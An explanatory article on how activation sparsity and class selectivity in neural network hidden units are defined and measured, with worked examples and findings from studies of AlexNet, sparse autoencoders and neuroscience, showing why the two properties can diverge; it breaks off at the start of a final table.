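# Activation sparsity and class selectivity in deep networks, and why they can come apart

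## Hidden units, firing and class labels

Activation sparsity and class selectivity are properties of the hidden units in an artificial neural network, the units between its input and its output. A layer has activation sparsity when few of its units are active on each input, or when each unit is active on few inputs. A unit has class selectivity when it responds much more to one labelled category of input, such as pictures of the digit 7, than to the others. Researchers measure both properties to understand what networks have learned, and to build networks that can learn new tasks without losing old ones. The two often increase together during training, but neither implies the other. A unit can be active on few inputs without favouring any class, and a unit that is active on every input can still respond much more to one class than to the rest.

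Activation sparsity and class selectivity are easiest to see in a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (Park, 2022) studies a small classifier that sorts MNIST images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Its hidden layer has 256 units. Each unit multiplies the pixel values by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation for that image. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce errors at the network's output. The labels enter the calculation only at that output, so training doesn't assign digits to hidden units, and any preference a unit has for one digit is a by-product.

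### The activation table

Park ran 10,000 test images through the network and recorded each hidden unit's activation on every image. The result is a table with 10,000 rows, one per image, and 256 columns, one per unit. Convolutional networks need an extra step because each filter produces a grid of numbers per image, called a feature map. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, treat each feature map as one unit and average its values, which gives one table entry per image.

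An example with invented numbers for six images and four units shows how to read such a table. A zero means the unit is inactive.

| Image | Label | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Population sparseness is how concentrated activity is across units for one input, measured along a row. Image 3 activates one of the four units, and image 2 activates three. Lifetime sparseness is how concentrated one unit's activity is across all inputs, measured down a column. Units A and C each fire on two images. Unit B is a dead unit, which fires on no images, and unit D is an always-on unit, which fires on all of them.

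Class selectivity is also computed down a column, but after grouping the rows by label and averaging within each group. Unit A averages 1.8 on the 3s and zero on the other digits. Unit C fires exactly as often but averages 0.35 on the 3s, zero on the 7s and 0.45 on the 8s, so its activity is not specific to one digit. Class selectivity is the only one of these measures that uses the labels. Swapping the labels of images 2 and 3 would leave every sparseness figure unchanged, but unit A would then respond to one 3 and one 7.

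The row and column readings can disagree even before class labels are considered. In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues describe a degenerate case in which the same few features are active on every example. Each example then has few active features, but those features are never off. Their method prevents this by forcing all features to have the same mean squared activity. Ordinary classifiers have no such constraint. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared the two readings in the last three layers of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16. It found more lifetime sparseness (measured for each unit across images) than population sparseness (measured for each image across units). Much of the difference came from a minority of units that fired very rarely, while the rest fired more freely than average.

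Lifetime sparseness is often called "selectivity", as *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) mentions, and neuroscientists use the word this way. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, a neuron has a selectivity of 1 if it responds to just one stimulus condition and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* applies the same formula across odours for a single cell and across cells for a single odour. Neither calculation groups the stimuli into classes, so a paper that reports "selective" units may have measured only how unevenly they respond across stimuli.

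### What "inactive" means

Whether a cell of the table counts as inactive depends on the nonlinear function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns max(0, x) for a pre-activation x, so every negative pre-activation becomes exactly zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps every pre-activation to a value strictly between 0 and 1. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the GELU, which behaves like a smoothed ReLU. It returns x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

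| Pre-activation | ReLU | Sigmoid | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.269 | −0.159 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 1.954 |

A unit's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which its activation exceeds a stated threshold. For ReLU the natural threshold is zero. Sigmoid activations are always positive, so a threshold of zero would give every sigmoid unit a firing rate of 100%. Sigmoid networks therefore need either a higher threshold or a measure that doesn't use one. Park, who used sigmoid units, avoided a threshold by using Hoyer sparsity, a graded score that rises as activity concentrates in fewer units. With a threshold of zero, a GELU unit fires exactly when its pre-activation is positive, but a unit with a negative pre-activation still passes a small negative number, up to 0.17 in magnitude, to the next layer, which can use it.

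In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with ReLU, and again with SiLU, a close relative of GELU that returns x times the sigmoid of x. With ReLU, 94.8% of the activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. When they replaced SiLU with ReLU for only the last 5% of training, 79.9% of activations became zero, so the low SiLU figure does not show that the network spread its activity almost evenly. The ReLU figure also needs careful interpretation, because many units in that model had incoming weights close to zero, and Lomeli and colleagues count them as dead. A dead unit adds a zero to every row of the table but does not distinguish between inputs. ReLU is prone to producing dead units because its gradient is zero for negative sums, so a unit whose sum is negative on every input receives no further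 correction.

Most current large language models use SiLU or GELU, which rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have tried several substitutes for counting zeros. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) counts negative pre-activations. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) looks at the derivative of the activation function, which for ReLU is nonzero exactly when the activation is, and which can stay sparse under some other functions even when the activations are not. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and looks for the highest proportion of zeros at which the model still retains 99% of its performance. That proportion tended to grow with model size in the families tested. It is useful for skipping computation, but it measures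 how many imposed zeros the model tolerates, which doesn't show that the zeroed units were silent to begin with.

### Sparse activations and sparse weights

"Sparse network" often means a network in which most weights are zero, which is different from one with sparse activations. Weights are fixed once training ends, while activations change from one input to the next. A unit with only three nonzero weights will fire on nearly every image if those weights connect it to pixels that are nearly always bright, and a unit connected to every pixel will hardly fire if its bias is negative enough. Aljundi, Rohrbach and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Selfless Sequential Learning*, note that a layer's few remaining weights may be spread over all its units, so that every unit is still in use.

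Designers can set weight sparsity and activation sparsity separately in one model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with, at the extreme, only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero. They limited activations much less strictly, to about one in four nonzero. The two were not fully independent in practice, since sparser weights also gave sparser activations in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. *SpaceNet* (2020), a method that trains sparse connections for a sequence of tasks, also produced highly sparse activations. But these findings are about particular training methods, so activation sparsity still has to be measured directly rather than inferred from the number of zero weights.

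### Features need not be classes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) discuss three possible stricter definitions and find fault with each. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out whatever a network has discovered that people have not. The third counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit to it. They lean towards this one but acknowledge that it is slightly circular.

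None of the three mentions class labels. The people who build a dataset choose its labels, and a network that has to predict them will usually need intermediate properties that several classes share. Elhage and colleagues give the colour red, a left-facing curve and a dog snout as examples. Suppose a classifier has to tell dog breeds apart, and one of its units fires only on snouts. The unit responds to one coherent thing, but its class selectivity is low because most breeds have a visible snout. Leavitt and Morcos similarly distinguish class selectivity from orientation selectivity, a much less abstract preference for edges at a certain angle. Park lists class, colour and shape as things a unit may be selective for, and measures selectivity for class. After summarising Park's results, *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) proposes that further work study units using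 a more general notion of feature.

A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent feature, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. This explanation treats each feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis per unit. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. In a layer with n units, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so.

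Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network trained to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at about 0.31 of full strength. That interference is tolerable because two rare features seldom occur together. In this argument, "sparse" describes a feature that is rare in the data. A unit that serves several such features may itself fire fairly often.

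When a layer has more features than units, some units must respond to more than one feature. But even in a layer with more units than features, the features can lie at an angle to the axes, and the units will then look polysemantic without any superposition. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it.

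### Why people expected a link

Part of the expectation comes from work on forgetting. Robert French argued in the 1990s that a network forgets an old task when it learns a new one because the tasks' representations overlap. Sparse activity reduces the overlap. Two unrelated images that each activate a random half of 256 units share about 64 active units, but they share only two or three if each activates a random tenth. Learning about one image then changes few of the weights that the other depends on, since an inactive ReLU unit passes back no gradient. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) applies this reasoning to networks that learn several unrelated tasks. Aljundi and colleagues tested it by penalizing units that are active at the same time, and found that sparse activations protected earlier tasks better than sparse weights did.

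Park extends the argument to selectivity, arguing that if each unit responds to one class, units that serve different classes do not overlap either. Although both properties reduce interference, a layer can have one without the other. Park's own illustration of perfect selectivity has 100 units and two classes, with 50 units for each class, so half the units are active on every input. It is just as easy to separate codes without selectivity. *Episodic looking* (2026) also argues that sparse codes protect against interference, but its memory network produces them with a mask computed by a fixed random projection of the input, so class labels play no part in choosing which units stay active.

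In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a sequence of artificial tasks whose true features they knew. The sparser the features were, the more their directions overlapped. Superposition predicts this, but the argument about active units might lead one to expect the opposite. More overlap did not always lead to more forgetting, because the network mainly forgot features that it represented both weakly and with much overlap.

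The expectation also comes from wanting to interpret a network unit by unit. In the ideal image classifier that Elhage and colleagues imagine, each unit fires only when one specific visual feature is present, and since most features are absent from most images, such a unit would fire rarely. The converse need not hold, because a unit that fires rarely may still respond to more than one feature. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, are built in the hope that rarely active units will each stand for one thing. Gao and colleagues remark that the quality of features seems closely related to activation sparsity, but only some of the units they examined in their own models were monosemantic across the training data. A unit can also be monosemantic without being class-selective.

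Suppose a digit classifier is tested on 10,000 images, with 1,000 of each digit. One hidden unit fires on only 100 images, about ten of each digit, and with the same strength each time. Its activation is sparse, but its average activation is nearly the same for every digit. A second unit is active on all 10,000 images, with an activation close to 3 on the 7s and close to 1 on the other digits, so a threshold at 2 would pick out the 7s almost perfectly.

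## How sparsity and class selectivity are measured

A sparsity measure turns one row of the activation table (one input, all units) or one column (one unit, all inputs) into a single number. In the formulas below, r stands for the n activations in that row or column, and Σ for a sum over them.

| Measure | Formula | Read along | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | inputs with r above a threshold ÷ n | column | 0 to 1, low is sparse |
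| Activity sparseness | 1 − (units with r above a threshold ÷ n) | row | 0 to 1, high is sparse |
| Treves–Rolls score | (Σr/n)² ÷ (Σr²/n) | either | 1/n to 1, low is sparse |
| Vinje–Gallant score | (1 − Treves–Rolls score) ÷ (1 − 1/n) | either | 0 to 1, high is sparse |
| Hoyer sparsity | (√n − Σr/√Σr²) ÷ (√n − 1) | either | 0 to 1, high is sparse |
| Kurtosis | mean of (r − average)⁴ ÷ (variance)² − 3 | either | −2 upwards, high is sparse |

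### Counting active cells

A firing rate is easy to understand, but it counts a tiny activation the same as a large one. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider a plain count of nonzero values useless for noisy data, and they dislike the thresholded version because the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, used a threshold of one standard deviation to compute activity sparseness for a model of vision. They note that this count discards most of the information about how activity is distributed.

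The average firing rate over all units equals the average fraction of units active per input, since both are the number of active unit-input pairs divided by the total number of pairs. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) reproduces a table by Földiák with ten stimuli and ten units in which both averages are 0.24. One stimulus activates a tenth of the units and another activates half of them. A layer's average firing rate therefore doesn't show whether all units fire occasionally or a few units do most of the firing.

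### Scores without a threshold

Hoyer sparsity, the Treves–Rolls score and the Vinje–Gallant score are all functions of n, the number of entries, and q = (Σr)²/Σr², which is an effective number of active entries. If k entries have the same positive value and the rest are zero, q equals k. The Treves–Rolls score is q/n, the Vinje–Gallant score is (n − q)/(n − 1), and Hoyer sparsity is (√n − √q)/(√n − 1). For a fixed n, all three rank rows by sparsity in the same order, but their values differ. When 64 of 256 units are equally active and the rest are zero, the Treves–Rolls score is 0.25, the Vinje–Gallant score is 0.75 and Hoyer sparsity is 0.53.

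Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity, including Hoyer sparsity, on six tests, four of which come from the study of income inequality. Sparsity should fall when activity moves from a more active entry to a less active one, or when every entry rises by the same amount. It should rise when one entry becomes very large or when zeros are added to the list. It should stay the same when every entry is multiplied by a constant or when the list is joined to an exact copy of itself. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, passed all six tests. Hoyer sparsity fails only the copying test: one active unit out of four scores 1, while two equally active units out of eight score 0.77. The discrepancy is small in wide layers (128 equally active units out of 512 score 0.52, against 0.53 for 64 out of 256), but it complicates comparisons between narrow ones.

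Because adding zeros raises the sparsity score, dead units make a layer score as sparser. If 50 of a layer's 100 units are equally active on some input, its Hoyer sparsity is 0.33. Adding 156 dead units raises this to 0.60, although the original units behave as before. A population sparseness score is therefore hard to interpret without a count of dead units. A dead unit's lifetime score is zero divided by zero, so anyone averaging over units has to decide whether to exclude it.

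All three scores also depend on the resting level of activity. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of macaques viewing 68 images and found an average Treves–Rolls score of 0.65. When they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate and set negative results to zero, the average fell to 0.33, which makes the same neurons look about twice as sparse. Sigmoid activations are always positive, which lowers Hoyer sparsity in the same way, so Hoyer scores from sigmoid and ReLU layers are not directly comparable.

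Kurtosis depends on how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. The formula subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0. Adding a constant to every activation leaves kurtosis unchanged, so a unit that is always on can score as high as one that is nearly always silent. Kurtosis also ignores whether the extreme values are high or low. A unit that fires at one fixed strength scores about 95 if it fires on either 1% or 99% of inputs, and −2, the minimum, if it fires on exactly half.

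### Rows, columns and the word "selectivity"

Lifetime and population sparseness are different quantities, but vision researchers often treated them as interchangeable because the same formulas serve for rows and columns. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out the difference. Willmore and Tolhurst measured both in several model codes for natural images and found that lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Codes built from Gabor-like filters, which respond to edges at particular angles, had rather low population sparseness, although their high lifetime kurtosis had given them a reputation for the opposite.

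Lehky and colleagues compared the two readings in a table of 674 monkey neurons and 806 photographs. The median kurtosis was 1.88 for single neurons across photographs and 9.61 for single photographs across neurons. Part of such a gap can be an artefact of differences in neurons' average firing rates. In their example, 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus and one fires at 100. The population has a Vinje–Gallant score of 0.41 for every stimulus, although each neuron has a lifetime score of zero because it responds identically to all of them. To control for this, they divided each neuron's responses by its own average. Median population kurtosis fell only to 7.98, but the median Vinje–Gallant score for the population fell from 0.56 to 0.36, much closer to the 0.29 for single neurons. The size of the gap therefore depended heavily on the formula.

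Lifetime and population sparseness can also lead to different experimental conclusions. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, played natural and computer-generated mouse calls to mice and recorded 46 neurons. Lifetime sparseness was about 4% lower for the generated calls, a small but statistically significant difference, while population sparseness did not differ significantly. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, a study of artificial networks that process visual motion, takes the safer approach of reporting both measures, applying the Vinje–Gallant formula once across units and once across stimuli.

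Lehky and colleagues follow neuroscience usage in calling lifetime sparseness "selectivity", and they reserve "sparseness" for the response of a population of neurons to a single stimulus. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* defines a "selectivity index" from one neuron's firing rates across stimuli, but machine-learning papers use the same name for a comparison between classes. In Földiák's table, a unit's "selectivity" is the fraction of stimuli that activate it, so a low number means a selective unit.

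Treating lifetime sparseness as a measure of selectivity does little harm when every stimulus is a separate condition. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, lifetime sparseness correlated at 0.69 to 0.80 with standard measures of selectivity for the orientation of striped patterns. In a labelled dataset, each class has many images, so the formula accounts for the labels only if it is applied to a unit's average activation for each class instead of its activations on single images.

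### Measures that use the labels

Measures of class selectivity differ mainly in whether they use a unit's average activation for each class, only its strongest activations, or the full distribution of its activations.

| Measure | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index (CCMAS) | (μ_A − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_A + μ_rest), where A is the class with the highest average activation | 0 to 1 |
| Precision | largest share of one class among the 60 or 100 most activating images | up to 1 |
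| Localist selectivity | whether every image of one class activates the unit more than every other image does | yes or no |
| Top-class selectivity | images of a class that exceed every image outside it ÷ all images of that class | 0 to 1 |
| Rafegas index | (N − M) ÷ (N − 1), where M classes account for most of the activation from the N strongest images | 0 to 1 |
| Mutual information | Σ p(c, r) log₂[p(c, r) ÷ (p(c)p(r))], summed over classes c and activation levels r | 0 to log₂ C bits for C equally common classes |

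Morcos and colleagues introduced the selectivity index in 2018 and used it to ask whether networks depend on their class-selective units. In the six-image table above, unit A scores 1, unit C scores 0.44 and the always-on unit D scores 0.07, while the dead unit B has no score. The range of 0 to 1 holds only if no average is negative, which ReLU guarantees but GELU does not.

If a unit's selectivity index is s, its average activation for the favoured class is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times its average for the rest, so 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 3 and 0.8 to a ratio of 9. When there are many classes, a unit can have a high index and still respond to many of them. For example, a unit that responds equally to 112 of 1,000 equally large classes, and to no others, has an index of 0.8 whichever of the 112 is treated as the favoured class.

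Averaging over a class also hides how responses vary between its images. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, constructed examples with ten classes of 100 images each. A unit that responds to only one image has an index of 1, as does a unit that responds to all 100 images of one class and no others. A third unit responds strongly to every image, but slightly more strongly to each image of one class than to any image outside it. Its index is only 0.06, even though a suitable threshold would identify that class without error.

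Precision comes from Zhou and colleagues (2015). They took the 60 images that activated a unit most, asked people what the important parts of those images showed, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% showed the same object. Gale and colleagues replaced the human judgements with the dataset's labels. Both versions use only the images that activate the unit most, so a unit can have high precision for a class even if a thousand other images of that class barely activate it.

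Localist selectivity is much stricter, since a single image out of place disqualifies a unit. Bowers and colleagues (2014) found units that met this standard in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, trained to recall series of words. One unit, for example, separated words containing the letter "j" from all others. Top-class selectivity, which Gale and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a graded version, and a unit that scores 100% is localist.

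Top-class selectivity still depends on the single image from outside the class that activates the unit most. AlexNet's output unit for goldfinches scored only 8.4%, although nearly all goldfinch images activated it more than most other images did. After the softmax, the final step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, the score for the same class was 95.2%. The softmax never changes which class has the highest output for an image, so the increase reflects a change of scale between images, not a change in the network's decisions.

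Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, also start from the images that activate each unit most strongly, using at most 100 per unit and only those that reach 70% of the unit's maximum activation. They weight each image by its activation relative to that maximum and add up the weights for each class. M is the smallest number of classes whose combined share of the total weight reaches a preset threshold. In VGG-M, an image classifier, they found highly class-selective units well before the final layers, including one for digital clocks in the second convolutional layer. The index usefully identifies all M classes, but its values bunch near 1. With 100 images, a unit with M = 10 still scores 0.91. Like precision, the index ignores weak responses to other images of a class.

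Mutual information measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It uses the whole distribution of activations and detects any dependence on class, including that of a unit that is silent for only one class. But it doesn't measure preference for a single class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that fires on every image of one class and no others carries 0.47 bits about the label, while a unit that fires on every image of five classes and no others carries 1 bit. Estimates from small samples need a correction, which Rolls and Tovee applied. They measured information about which individual image a monkey had seen, rather than its category, and found an average of 0.4 bits per neuron for 20 faces and 0.07 bits for 20 other images. Perfect identification of one image among 20 would take 4.3 bits.

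### The same units under different measures

Gale and her co-workers applied several of these measures to AlexNet, the 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They ran more than a million photographs through the trained network and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They recorded 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6), and 2,239 in the second (fc7). None of these units was localist. The averages in the 2019 paper show how far the other measures diverged.

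| Average over units | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index, highest-scoring class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Selectivity index, second class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision over the top 100 images | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |

One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly. The two nearly equal scores count against the index, because a unit selective for one class should score much lower for the next-highest class.

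Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined the units that looked most selective. One fc6 unit had an index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, meaning that 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were about 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified monarchs in the dataset. The other monarchs were spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. An fc7 unit with an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97 had the highest top-class selectivity of any hidden unit they tested, at 8%. At least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did.

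A lower threshold would include more monarch butterflies but also many more other images. Gale and colleagues balanced the two with a measure called informedness, which is the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it, at the threshold where this difference is largest. The best unit, again for monarchs, scored 0.91 out of a possible 1. But other images outnumbered monarchs by about 580 to 1, so even a small share of them was far larger than the number of monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs, though by their own counts the figure is at most about 98%.

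They also asked people to look at images generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible, and to say whether these showed a common object. At least 80% of viewers saw one for 59% of output units, but for only 4% of conv5 units and 3% of fc6 units. Even when viewers agreed, the object they saw often differed from the class with the highest index. For example, viewers agreed that one conv5 unit's images showed dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

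These results make it hard to call AlexNet's hidden units detectors of ImageNet classes in the strict sense, though the units may still respond to something specific. Gale and colleagues suggest that the fc6 butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. They acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. Martin, working with a variety of smaller models, also found that scores on common selectivity measures cluster at the top or bottom of their scales, so a layer can look highly selective or hardly selective depending on the measure.

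### Agreement on face selectivity

*Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four ways of finding face-selective units in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was a face selectivity index, with a cutoff that required a unit to respond roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other images. Another was d-prime, which divides the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and to other images by the spread of those responses. The other two were statistical tests, a Wilcoxon test and a set of t-tests comparing faces with each non-face category.

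When Lado and Dobs treated each position in a feature map separately, the index classed up to 20% of positions as face-selective, while d-prime and the two tests classed at most 3%. When they summarised each feature map as one number, d-prime selected the most, up to 35% of the maps. These percentages depend on each method's cutoff, so they also compared how the methods ranked the maps. The two tests and d-prime gave similar rankings, but the index gave a different one. None of the four rankings closely matched a ranking of the maps by how much removing each one harmed face recognition. The index came closest, with a correlation of only 0.29 in absolute value.

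The choice of method mattered much less for reading out information. Lado and Dobs took 96 feature maps chosen by each method and trained a simple classifier on their activations to tell apart the faces of 100 people. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets. The methods may find equally useful maps, or information about identity may be spread so widely that many different selections would work. From the middle layers onwards, the methods agreed more in a trained network than in an untrained one, and agreement increased with depth only in the trained network.

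## When one property implies the other

A ReLU unit that fires for only one class cannot fire more often than that class occurs. If the class makes up a fraction p of the inputs, and the unit fires on a fraction h of the inputs in that class, its overall firing rate is p × h, which is at most p. With C equally common classes, this limit is 1/C, so a unit that fires only for 7s in a balanced set of ten digits fires on at most 10% of images. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 0.1%.

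A ReLU unit has a selectivity index of exactly 1 if and only if it fires for only one class, so an index of 1 limits how many images the unit can fire on. An index even slightly below 1 sets no such limit. For example, a unit with an activation of 1,000 on every 7 and 1 on every other digit has an index of 0.998, but it fires on every image. The limit never applies to sigmoid units because their activation is never exactly zero.

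AlexNet's butterfly unit, which has an index of 0.92, fired on about 17% of the photographs that Gale and colleagues used. Monarchs made up 0.17% of those photographs, so the unit fired at about a hundred times the limit. Only about 1% of the photographs that activated it showed monarchs.

### Rare firing without selectivity

Sparse activation does not imply class selectivity, because a unit's firing rate depends on how many inputs activate it, regardless of their labels. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three image models. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents and kept at most 32 active per image, so the average latent fired on at most 0.39% of images. They then measured each latent's class purity on ImageNet, the share of its activating images that come from its most frequent class. Average purity was 0.22,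 0.24 and 0.29 for the three models, so on average more than 70% of the images that activated a latent came from outside its most frequent class.

Part of the link between sparsity and selectivity is arithmetic. If a unit fires on a fraction f of inputs and a class makes up a fraction p, that class can account for at most p/f of the inputs that activate the unit. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. A latent that fires at the average rate of 0.39% is active on 195 images, so its purity is at most 50/195, or 0.26. The average purity over latents can be a little higher than this, because latents that fire less often have a higher limit. When Jacquier and colleagues allowed 128 active latents per image, the limit at the average rate fell to 0.06, and average purity fell to between 0.07 and 0.19.

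These latents were still much more selective for class than chance, since a latent that fired on 195 images at random would have a purity of only 0.01 or 0.02. Many of them probably respond to something that several classes share, which purity for a single class cannot detect.

### Few classes or unequal classes

The 1/C limit is strict for ImageNet but weak when there are few classes. With two equally common classes, a unit that fires for only one of them can still fire on half of all inputs, which few people would call sparse. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) looked for latents that help predict a text's sentiment, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. The highest-ranked latent was active on 74% of inputs. If the two sentiments are equally common, at most 68% of the inputs that activate this latent can have the same sentiment. Another highly ranked latent was active on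 only 5.2% of inputs, so a latent that is useful for this task can be active on most inputs or on very few.

When classes are unequal in size, a unit that fires for only one class can fire on no more than that class's share of the inputs. If 90% of a set of medical scans are healthy, a unit that fires only for healthy scans may fire on 90% of the set, while a unit that fires only for a disease found in 1% of scans can fire on no more than 1%. Both units have a selectivity index of 1. Changing the mix of scans changes both firing rates, even though the network stays the same.

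### Three layers of 100 units

Three invented layers show how far the two properties can separate. Each has 100 units and receives images from ten equally common classes.

In layer A, ten units have an activation of 1 on every image and the other 90 are dead. In layer B, each class has its own ten units, which have an activation of 1 on images of that class and 0 otherwise. In layer C, each class again has its own ten units, but they have an activation of 5 on their own class and 1 on all the others.

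| Layer | Activations on each image | Firing rates | Hoyer sparsity | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 1, 90 at 0 | 100% for ten units, 0% for 90 | 0.76 | 0 |
| B | ten at 1, 90 at 0 | 10% for every unit | 0.76 | 1 |
| C | ten at 5, 90 at 1 | 100% for every unit | 0.27 | 0.67 |

For layers A and B, the activations on any image add up to 10 and their root sum of squares is √10, so Hoyer sparsity is (10 − 10/√10)/9, or 0.76. For layer C, the sum is 140 and the root sum of squares is √340, so Hoyer sparsity is (10 − 140/√340)/9, or 0.27. The class selectivity index for layer C is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.67. Dead units strictly have no index, but Park, like Leavitt and Morcos, adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which gives dead units an index of 0. Layer A's average index is therefore 0 whether or not it includes the dead units.

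Every row of layer A contains the same numbers as a row of layer B in a different order. Population sparseness ignores the order, so no measure of it can distinguish the two layers. Measures of lifetime sparseness can, because layer A's units are always on or always off, while layer B's units each fire on a tenth of images.

Even the two kinds of sparseness together do not determine selectivity. Suppose the images are divided into ten equal groups, each with the same mix of classes, and ten units are assigned to each group instead of to each class. Every row and column of the activation table then contains the same numbers as in layer B. Hoyer sparsity is still 0.76 and every firing rate is still 10%, but the selectivity index is 0 for every unit. Park's suggestion, based on earlier work, that sparsity and selectivity "seem closely related" may be true of trained networks, but it does not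 follow from the definitions.

Layer C is selective although none of its units is ever off. The next layer can use its biases to subtract 1 from each activation, which leaves layer B's pattern at four times the strength. Something similar can happen in a trained network. In the ResNet18 image classifier that Leavitt and Morcos trained on 200 classes, nearly all units had a nonzero activation on nearly every image, yet the average selectivity index was 0.35, which means about twice the activation for the favoured class as for the rest. One reason the units were so rarely at zero is that each one is the average of a whole feature map, which is zero only if the filter produces no activation anywhere in the image.

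A selective unit's activity must be somewhat uneven, even if the unit is never silent. The Treves–Rolls score across all inputs is 1 when activity is even. With ten equal classes, a unit with a selectivity index of 0.67 can score at most 0.58, which is what layer C's units score. With 100 classes the maximum rises to 0.87, because the favoured class is a smaller part of the data. Population sparseness also weakens with more classes. If layer C had 100 classes and one unit for each, its index would still be 0.67, but its Hoyer sparsity would drop from 0.27 to 0.07.

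### Units that respond to several classes

Between the extremes of one class and all classes are units that respond to several. Suppose a unit has the same average activation, a, for k of C equally common classes and is silent for the others. The highest class average is a. Of the remaining C − 1 classes, k − 1 also average a, so the mean of the rest is a(k − 1)/(C − 1). Putting these into the selectivity index and simplifying gives

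index = (C − k)/(C + k − 2).

The table assumes that the unit fires on every image of its k classes.

| Classes that activate the unit | Firing rate | Selectivity index | Share of activating images from any one of those classes |
|---|---|---|---|
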